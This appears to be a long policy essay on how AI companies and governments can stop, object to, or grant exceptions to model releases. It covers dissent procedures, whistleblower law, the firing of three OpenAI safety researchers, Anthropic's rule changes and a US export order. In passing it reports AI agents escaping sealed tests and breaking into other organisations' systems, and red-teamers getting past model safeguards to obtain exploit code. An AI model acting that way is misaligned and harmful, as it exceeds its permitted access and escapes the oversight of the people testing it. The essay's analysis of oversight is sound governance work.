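Tarn Labs could combine these practices as follows. Anyone who has worked on a model, its tests or its safeguards may object to a decision about it, as may outside evaluators with access to the model. In one page, the objector names the decision, describes what could go wrong, gives the evidence and states what finding would change their mind. They do not have to prove that harm will follow. Staff can file at any time before the step takes place, or later if they have new evidence.

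The executive who wants to proceed must answer in writing within two working days, and the answer must address the evidence, not just cite a launch date. Until the executive answers, Tarn takes no step it cannot undo, but reversible work may continue. If the executive misses the deadline, the hold stays in place.

If the objector is not satisfied, the case goes to three reviewers from outside the executive's team, one of whom the objector proposes. The reviewers have three working days to advise the stop authority, which then decides under its usual voting rule. If they miss the deadline, the authority decides without their advice. A withdrawn objection stays in the file and still goes to the stop authority.

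Reports of broken rules and emergencies need other routes:

| What the employee has seen | Who deals with it | What happens to the model |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard that meets the rules but seems too weak | The executive who wants to proceed, then the reviewers and the stop authority | Irreversible steps wait for a decision |
| A manager skipping a required test | An investigator from outside the manager's team | It waits until someone has run the test |
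| An agent reaching the internet from a sealed test | The staff on duty | The run stops at once, and the discussion comes afterwards |

Rosenbacke and colleagues want a company to write the record of dissent before acting on the decision, and to show in it whether the decision-maker accepted, overrode or ignored each challenge. If staff add an objection afterwards, the file will make it look as though somebody considered it, even though it came too late to change anything. They also want at least one challenger whose pay and promotion do not depend on the decision going through.

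Under their proposal, the public would learn who made the decision and whether anyone challenged it, but only an outside supervisor would see the challengers' names. A junior tester could then object without becoming known across the industry as a troublemaker. Inside the company, the tester's name is harder to hide because a detailed technical objection often reveals who wrote it. Tarn would therefore need to protect objectors even when everyone knows who they are, for example by having someone outside the management line review their next appraisal.

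### Anthropic's channels and the whistleblower laws

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy lets staff report, anonymously or by name, that the company has broken its own rules. They can report to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) or to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, staff must also have the option of reporting to a board member. The company promises to investigate promptly, document the findings and protect the person who made the report from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those that investigators could not substantiate. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly and may also tell the public.

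Including unsubstantiated reports helps directors notice when several weak complaints concern the same team, but a report still under investigation could take almost three months to reach them. In March 2026 Anthropic published a revised reporting and anti-retaliation policy that added channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal option helps employees who are unsure whether a rule applies and do not want to accuse a colleague.

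AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, analysed an earlier version of the policy. It found that the channel seemed open to research partners and evaluation organisations as well as staff, but that the policy covered only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Other misconduct fell under policies that Anthropic had not published.

An employee who thinks a decision follows the rules but is wrong has to rely on the internal criticism that accompanies each Risk Report. The policy does not require anyone to answer that criticism in writing, and an objection does not delay a launch. Anthropic could change its existing process to require a written answer and to delay a launch when someone objects.

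The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise an employer, in ways that could discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. This promise matters because such agreements can put people's shares at risk if they criticise their former employer. OpenAI released former employees from agreements of this kind in May 2024.

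California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such an employee can report concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The second ground doesn't require a violation, but the risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

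Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to the person who used it and inform their officers and directors at least once a quarter. In court, an employee must show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway for legitimate reasons.

From 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act extends the Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. Employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. Employees may also go straight to the authorities, and the European AI Office has opened an anonymous channel. The directive protects public disclosure if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. If a worker suffers after making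 a report, the court presumes retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. Some of these protections are stronger than California's, but they apply to breaches of law, so a tester whose only concern is that a 5% failure rate is too high may not be protected.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The three had pressed the company to keep its models' reasoning readable and to work more closely with outsiders. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

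Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, gives the fullest account. On 1 September the news site The Information described a new technique in OpenAI's Astra model that revealed less of the model's reasoning. OpenAI began to investigate the leak, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then of Redwood Research, who was under contract to help with METR's investigation. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three. Neither side disputes the phone checks or the use of disappearing messages.

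OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a public statement quoted in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company adds that each had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote of a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. OpenAI has not said publicly what that breach was.

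The researchers say that they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company and never received a written explanation. Each heard a different reason:

- Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he replied that "talking to METR was my job" and that he believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents.
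- Balesni was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He says that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a proposal on readable reasoning with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.
- Wang was told that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says that she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI says the access itself was not the problem.

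Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and the public evidence does not settle whether the denial is true. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi concedes that a company with good reasons for a dismissal may have legal and ethical grounds for keeping them private. But privacy doesn't explain why OpenAI would withhold written reasons from the researchers themselves. Without written reasons, the three cannot answer the charge, and their former colleagues cannot tell which conduct to avoid.

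That uncertainty is already doing harm, whatever the truth about the three. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. Embedded evaluators depend on such conversations because they can rarely learn from documents which test an engineer distrusts. In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Anthropic has gone some way towards this by listing what its staff may not share with METR. The list includes model architecture, the subject of OpenAI's leak investigation.

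A good rule would also name the approved channel and require its messages to be kept. Korbak describes disappearing messages as ordinary security practice in Silicon Valley, and they protect secrets if someone steals a phone. But they also destroy the evidence that could have shown what the researchers did or did not share. A channel that preserved the messages and gave an independent director access to them would have protected both the researchers and the company.

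Whistleblower law gives this kind of contact little protection. SB 53's list of protected recipients does not include outside evaluators, so an employee who takes a warning to METR has less protection than one who takes it to the attorney general. Legislators could extend the list to evaluators whom a company has formally admitted. On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives asked Sam Altman to promise not to dismiss employees for sharing safety information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they also asked what the three had shared and with whom, and wanted answers by 13 November. In the same letter, they complained that OpenAI had omitted the two employees' warnings about monitoring from its reply to an earlier inquiry.

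### Delays, leaks and bad faith

Executives have reason to worry that easy dissent will slow work down. If 200 employees at Tarn Labs could each impose a five-day hold on the same launch, one after another, they could block it for 1,000 working days, or about four years. Time limits on each objection would not prevent this unless Tarn also handled all objections to a decision at the same time and renewed the hold only if a later objection brought new evidence. Objections would then usually delay a launch by a week at most, plus the time the stop authority takes to decide. Staff could avoid even that delay by objecting while the tests are still running.

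Leaks are a harder problem, because a good objection describes exactly how a safeguard fails, and an attacker would want to know that. A confidential channel with a short list of readers reduces the risk, and the objector can leave instructions for an attack out of the one-page version. Employees may also be less tempted to go to a journalist if they get a serious answer inside the company, but if the company ignores their objections, that may persuade them to go outside.

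A company must still be able to punish someone who invents evidence or sells secrets. It should punish only people who knew that a claim was false or who used the procedure for some other purpose, such as helping a competitor. Being wrong cannot count as bad faith, because a company that takes small risks of catastrophe seriously will hear many mistaken objections. The executive whose launch was delayed should not decide what counts as bad faith. Before dismissing anyone who had objected within the past year, Tarn could give the employee written reasons and a chance to reply, and have an independent director examine the evidence. The director could apply the test that SB 53 sets for the courts and ask whether Tarn would clearly have dismissed the person if they had not objected.

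## Approving exceptions and overriding a stop

A dissent procedure makes a company answer an objection before it goes ahead. The company may still decide to go ahead, because whoever wrote the rule did not foresee the case or because waiting would do more harm than the risk. If there were no way around a stop, the stop authority would soon lose support inside the company. But staff under pressure tend to use whichever route around a stop attracts the least attention, so each route needs a suitable approver.

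### Four ways past a stop

Suppose Tarn Labs requires two separate tests of a safeguard before a launch, and by Friday staff have completed only one. The head of products wants to launch on Monday and could ask the safety board for an exception, which would let this model launch but keep the rule in force for the next. If the board refused, the chief executive might override it. The head of products could also reinterpret the rule by arguing that one test spread over two days counts as two, or persuade the company to change the rule to require only one test.

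| Way past the stop | What happens to the rule | Who should approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Exception | It still applies to every other case | The stop authority, on a written request |
| Override | It stays, but a superior sets aside a decision made under it | Independent directors who did not ask for the launch |
| Reinterpretation | Its words stay the same and their meaning changes | The stop authority, after advice from someone with no part in the launch |
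| Rule change | It changes for every later case | The board of directors, with the consent of an outside body |

Exceptions and overrides leave a record that someone bypassed a rule. If someone reinterprets the rule instead, the record shows only that the model passed, so the company should document a doubtful interpretation as thoroughly as an exception. A rule change is easier to see if the company publishes its rules, but it affects many more models.

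The person who wants an exception should not approve it, as NASA's handling of the space shuttle's O-rings shows. In 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, a NASA manager, imposed a launch constraint because of damage to the seals. He also had the authority to waive it, and he did so for each of the six flights before the Challenger disaster. The commission that investigated the disaster found that NASA had no system that required all levels of management to consider such waivers.

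Each safe flight made the next waiver look more reasonable, but it was weak evidence that the waivers were safe. If every flight had a 5% chance of disaster, six in a row would land safely about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). Someone with no stake in launching might have asked why a temporary waiver had become routine.

### Exceptions that nobody approved or ended

Sometimes a company goes past a stop without asking anyone. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve releases of their most capable models. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times he had heard from others that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India in 2022, before its public release, without the board's approval. A Microsoft spokesman denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model, but the company later confirmed that they had used GPT-4 without the board's approval.

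Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), adds that OpenAI's independent directors learned of the breach when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway, just after a six-hour board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. The central claim therefore holds up. It is less clear whether someone at Microsoft knowingly skipped the approval or thought that a limited test did not count as a release, which a written request would have settled.

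At Anthropic, an exemption reached people it wasn't meant for. The Next Web reports that the company's bioweapons classifiers, which block dangerous answers, did not cover 133 million exchanges with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), a Russian news article, traces the gap to a setting meant only for Anthropic staff. The setting switched off both blocking and logging, so the monitoring systems had nothing to detect.

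About 50,000 vetted contractors used the affected platforms. Anthropic later searched the conversations with one of its models, which flagged 1,197 transcripts, 757 of them from the company's own teams. Staff found no clear malicious use. But Anthropic published its February 2026 Risk Report while this large gap in the safeguard was still open. The report did not treat these platforms as a source of risk, and the executives who approved it were relying on the safeguard. An exemption tied to named users, with an expiry date, would have failed visibly when the contractors' traffic began to use it.

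### Why Anthropic ended its promise to pause

Anthropic made its most disputed rule change on 24 February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause if it could not meet its own safety requirements. The promise had always been weaker than many readers thought because it had an escape clause, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. At first the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection.

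The argument for the change is that companies face a collective-action problem, in which no company acting alone can get the result that all of them could get together. In Anthropic's view, if one company paused alone, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

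Anthropic gave two further reasons. First, its thresholds had been hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, but this did not prove that they were dangerous. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such a study ended. Second, the company doubted that it could meet its most demanding requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded in a study that security against the most capable states was not yet possible.

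Much depends on whether a pause would change what competitors do. Suppose a lone pause would raise the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points, because careless rivals would take the lead, while a pause that the others joined would lower it by 18. If *q* is the probability that they would join, pausing reduces the expected risk when

18*q* > 2(1 − *q*),

or when *q* is above 10%. Anthropic's argument requires *q* to be small. Williams and Freund think that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and could have prompted collective action, though they also doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused.

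Rivals' speed also depends partly on Anthropic. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's August report, thezvi (2026) notes that other developers train on the outputs of Anthropic's models, learn from its research and push harder when they fall behind. If so, a pause by Anthropic would slow its rivals a little even if none of them agreed to stop.

Other critics object to the broken promise itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly but argues that people had relied on the old commitments and that breaking them makes later coordination between companies and governments harder. On 18 November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the February change.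 More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

Williams and Freund view the new policy more favourably, because they think Anthropic would probably have escaped its old promise by arguing that its models added little risk. The old rules also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger costly safeguards or a pause. They prefer that Anthropic changed the policy openly, but would have liked more promises that do not depend on competitors, such as requiring the board's approval for models above a certain level of ability.

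That suggestion answers the collective-action argument well. Asking directors to approve a dangerous model takes days, not months, and would not give any competitor the lead. The argument is a reason for Anthropic not to pause alone indefinitely, but it is not a reason to let two executives decide on their own that competition justifies going ahead.

### When competitors' models justify the risk

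Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) takes that decision away from the two executives only when the company relies heavily on marginal risk, the risk its own model adds to that from other companies' models. Suppose five companies each sell a model that would help a terrorist equally well, and the yearly chance of an attack is 5% as long as any of the models is on sale. If one company withdraws its model, the terrorist uses another, and the chance stays at 5%. Each company can therefore truthfully report that its own model adds no risk, and if all five reason this way, none will stop selling, even though together they account for the whole 5%.

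Anthropic's Risk Report must cover more if the company determines that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk (the risk its own systems add). The report must then compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the assessment, describe any benefits of continuing, and list what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) must both explicitly approve the report, so either can block it by not acting.

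The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) can still decide alone when the comparison with competitors "partly" supports the decision but does not play "a major role". In doubtful cases, Anthropic could delete the comparison from the report and ask whether the rest would still support going ahead. If it would not, the comparison played a major role.

The rule may also miss launches between Risk Reports. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic conceded that a determined state might well gain access to the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing its weights, but did not consider this risk higher than for other models then on the market. This marginal-risk argument is only one of several in the assessment. The system card describes the RSO as making the final determination on such updates and does not mention approval by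 the board or the LTBT.

Anthropic has three commitments that depend on its competitors: the two promises to delay work, and a weaker one about matching better safeguards.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
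| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument | To reduce risk at least as well as they do | Yes, until it does |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

None of these commitments requires a delay in a close race with one careless competitor, because Anthropic would then have no clear lead and could not show that all its competitors are careful. Both the company and its critics fear this kind of race most. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, and its training delay in November shows that it sometimes will. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. If competitors let outsiders check their safeguards,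 Anthropic would find the second commitment harder to avoid.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers a case that Anthropic's commitments leave out. If another frontier developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires for those abilities. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are more protective.

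Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when the framework came out. The public acknowledgement is a strength because it would let outsiders challenge the decision. The floor is less reassuring. Suppose OpenAI's filter stops 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stops 50%. A filter that stopped 60% would still be more protective than the rival's, but it would let through 40% of dangerous requests instead of 1%. OpenAI would then have to argue that attackers could use the rival's model anyway, as the five companies do in the terrorism example. If every developer had such a clause, one careless release could weaken safeguards across the industry.

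The clause does not name an approver. Under the ordinary procedure, the decision would be made by the chief executive, who is under the most pressure to match the rival. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would be a better approver because its members are not allowed to consider shareholders' losses.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause, because the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's careless release could therefore lower the standard in an ordinary review, and the framework would not require OpenAI to announce the change. The group could prevent this by giving two answers in each recommendation, one that considers rivals' models and one that ignores them. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to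 the most serious risks. The revision it promised in August would be a good occasion to name an approver.

### Rule changes close to a release

When a company changes a rule shortly before a model has to meet it, outsiders can seldom tell whether the company learned something or found that the model would fail. Anthropic provides the clearest examples because it publishes a dated list of its rule changes, which many companies do not.

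On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, the protections it requires for models that might help people make biological weapons. The standard already didn't require protection against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The amendment extended this exclusion to all state-compromised insiders and to sophisticated insiders acting on their own. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated the standard.

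Anthropic's stated reason was that the danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a trick to defeat the safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft. It added that relatively few employees might be capable of stealing a model. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether the group was small, because it seemed to include anyone with access to systems that process the weights, perhaps most of the technical staff. Anthropic's reason is plausible for biological weapons, but if the company could not have met the older standard by 22 May, an exception with an end date would have been more informative than an amended footnote.

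The same thing happened a year later. On 26 May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия*, the old threshold covered models that significantly help attackers. The new one covers only models that can functionally replace scarce human experts. Two weeks later Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners and judged that it fell below the new threshold, though much less clearly than earlier models had.

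The system card also describes the unguarded model as able to "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which sounds much like the old threshold. In one exercise, Anthropic paired six biologists with experts in using language models and asked each pair to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the three pairs without a plant disease specialist did better than all three pairs that had one. Anthropic added new biology filters to Fable 5, the public version of the model, even though by its own reading the model had not crossed the threshold.

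On 8 July, one week before the date that its August Risk Report covers, Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated AI research. It clarified that a model does not cross the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The threshold determines when an outsider must review a heavily redacted report and when the first two competitor commitments apply, so a small change in its wording can remove several protections at once.

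Companies need to be able to relax a rule. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months because rushed tests were worse. thezvi accepts that companies must sometimes loosen rules, since otherwise nobody would dare to write strict ones, but wants a much stronger justification when a release is pending.

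At Anthropic, the two executives who approve Risk Reports also propose changes to the policy, though the board must approve them. A new version can take effect on the day Anthropic publishes it. Applying looser rules only to models whose training began after publication would prevent anyone from loosening a rule to pass a model that was about to fail. Stricter rules could apply at once.

### Aducanumab and the question the advisers never got

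In November 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consulted 11 outside advisers about aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. The drug clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Biogen had halted two large trials in 2019 because the drug seemed unlikely to work. A later analysis of one trial found that patients on the high dose had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo, but the other trial showed no benefit. The FDA asked whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten advisers voted no and one was uncertain.

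The FDA approved aducanumab anyway on 7 June 2021. It conceded that doubt remained about the benefit to patients and used accelerated approval, which accepts a biological measure, in this case the fall in amyloid, if it is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. FDA staff had told the advisers the previous November that they were not using amyloid in that way, so the advisers never voted on the FDA's eventual grounds for approval.

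Three members of the committee resigned within days. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard, called the decision probably the worst drug approval in recent American history. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage of the drug to patients in clinical trials. Biogen abandoned the drug in January 2024 and ended the trial that was meant to confirm its benefit. The company said it was moving resources to other drugs and denied that safety or effectiveness was the reason.

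The FDA had the legal power to disagree with its advisers, and its argument about amyloid had some merit. Lecanemab, which also clears amyloid, slowed decline by 27% in a large trial reported in 2022. That result supports using amyloid as a measure but does not show that aducanumab helped anyone. The override was weak mainly because the FDA changed the question after the vote and gave Biogen until about 2030 to produce the missing evidence. A congressional investigation also criticised FDA staff for working unusually closely with Biogen, including on a joint briefing document for the advisers.

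If an AI company's leaders find a new reason to proceed after their safety advisers have said no, they should take that reason to the same advisers and ask for a second vote within a few days. If the leaders still override the advice, they should set a short deadline for the missing evidence and withdraw the model if the evidence does not arrive in time.

### A filled-in exception record

Exceptions that each look harmless to the person who approves them may together carry a substantial risk. If Tarn Labs grants 20 in a year, and each has an independent 1% chance of leading to serious harm, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The safety board therefore needs a list of all exceptions in force whenever it considers another.

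Suppose a public health agency wants to use Heron, Tarn's new model, to investigate an unexplained fever. Only one of the two required teams has finished testing the safeguard meant to keep Heron from helping with biological weapons. The head of products asks for an exception, and the board's record reads as follows.

| Entry | Tarn's record |
|---|---|
| Rule not met | Two teams must test the biological safeguard before anyone outside Tarn uses a model. The second team needs ten more days. |
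| Scope | Heron only, for 25 named scientists at the agency |
| Reason | The agency has to identify the cause of the fever now. Tarn's previous model misread 9 of 40 sample files; Heron misread 1. |
| Known weakness | The first team got past the safeguard in 3 of 400 attempts, each time after more than 50 messages. |
| Compensating safeguards | Heron runs only on Tarn's computers. Each conversation ends after 20 messages. A biologist on duty reads every flagged exchange within 15 minutes and can cut off access. |
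| Approver | The safety board, by four votes to one, on 3 March. The head of products has no vote. |
| Recorded dissent | One member objects that the biologist will see a dangerous answer only after the user has it. The board agrees, and for that reason refused the agency's request for 200 users. |
| Expiry | 17 March at 18:00, when Tarn's computers stop answering the agency. An extension needs the second team's results and a new vote. |
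| Earlier end | Access stops at once if the second team gets past the safeguard within 20 messages, or if anyone outside the named group uses Heron. |
| Who receives the record | The directors, the staff on duty, both testing teams and Tarn's outside evaluators, all before access begins. The agency receives the limits and the expiry date. |

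## Stop powers held by governments and courts

A company can waive or rewrite its own safety rules, but not an order from a government or court. As of December 2026, few governments can give such an order about an AI model, and most of their powers begin only when the model reaches the market. The United States nevertheless used a law meant for exports to force two leading models offline in June 2026.

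### What the European Commission can order

The European Union has the most explicit stop power. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. According to *Article 93*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, the Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

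A provider that ignores one of these requests, intentionally or through negligence, can be fined up to 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. A very successful model might earn more than that in a few months, so the fine alone might not make a determined company obey.

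The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office, which supervises the companies, prefers to start with informal talks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If talks are not enough, the office can demand documents. It can evaluate the model if the documents are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the office appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including source code. Before requesting a measure, the office may also open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case.

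The Commission can skip some of these steps. It needs an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" before it can request measures against a systemic risk, but for a withdrawal or recall the Act requires only that the request be necessary and appropriate. A recall without an evaluation would be hard to defend in court. The EU's Court of Justice can review all the Commission's decisions under the Act, according to the passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. A decision stays in force during a legal challenge unless the court suspends it.

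A later amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, but the Commission's updated text marks no change to Article 93. The amendment also gave the AI Office sole supervision of AI systems built on a model from the same company or group, with some exceptions, according to a European Parliament summary.

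Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the European Commission sent its first binding requests for information in late August, some of them about safety and security. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. So far it has sent the two companies only requests for information, but Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek article citing Bloomberg, reports that formal investigations of both might open in December or January.

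The AI Office has few people for this work. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, counts 38 on its safety team and 34 on its compliance team. The Commission has asked for 38 more. It must also expect political retaliation, since President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google.

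The EU AI Act is weakest on internal deployment. It covers models that a provider places on the market, and its preamble excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before then. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) examines two readings, neither of them settled law, that could bring internal deployment under the Act. A company might place a model on the market by building it into an internal AI system, or a court might read "placing on the market" to include a company's use of the model in its own business.

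*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, an Italian article in Punto Informatico, quotes a Commission official who said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the Commission could punish a company after such an escape and perhaps prevent another, but it could not order the company to stop the test that leads to the first escape.

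### California, New York and China

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new model, tell the state about serious incidents, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Either state's attorney general can seek penalties in court, up to $1 million per violation in California, but neither law lets an official block a release.

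Both states considered going further. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed the attorney general to ask a court to intervene. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025, but amendments agreed with the governor removed it.

Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a penalty if a company releases a dangerous model that its own framework committed it to holding back. But the company may change the framework before releasing the model, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of the change.

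China comes closest to requiring permission in advance. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The rules do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. The checks focus on a model's output, especially about politics.

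### The American order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply. By midnight it had switched off both models for everyone, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the order.

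Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never so broadly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal grounds cited in the letter. One was a regulation on military intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, although the order covered foreigners from every country. The other was a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

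Both grounds depend on whether using a model counts as an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released" to them. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but doesn't see the weights. The department had also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

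The government's best reply is that a foreign company can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, so access may eventually give away the technology. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) judges the legal basis plausible, most clearly for the weights. But Rozenshtein also notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

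No court settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, which sued over the order on 23 June, dropped its case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the company.

#### The reasons behind the order

Lutnick's letter gave no details of the national security concern. Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and written code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. He said the bypass was serious enough to help make a cyberweapon work.

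Anthropic disputed the danger and wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that recalling models for narrow bypasses like this one would essentially halt all new releases by frontier developers. It later ran the exploit task on eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and all eight produced the same demonstration.

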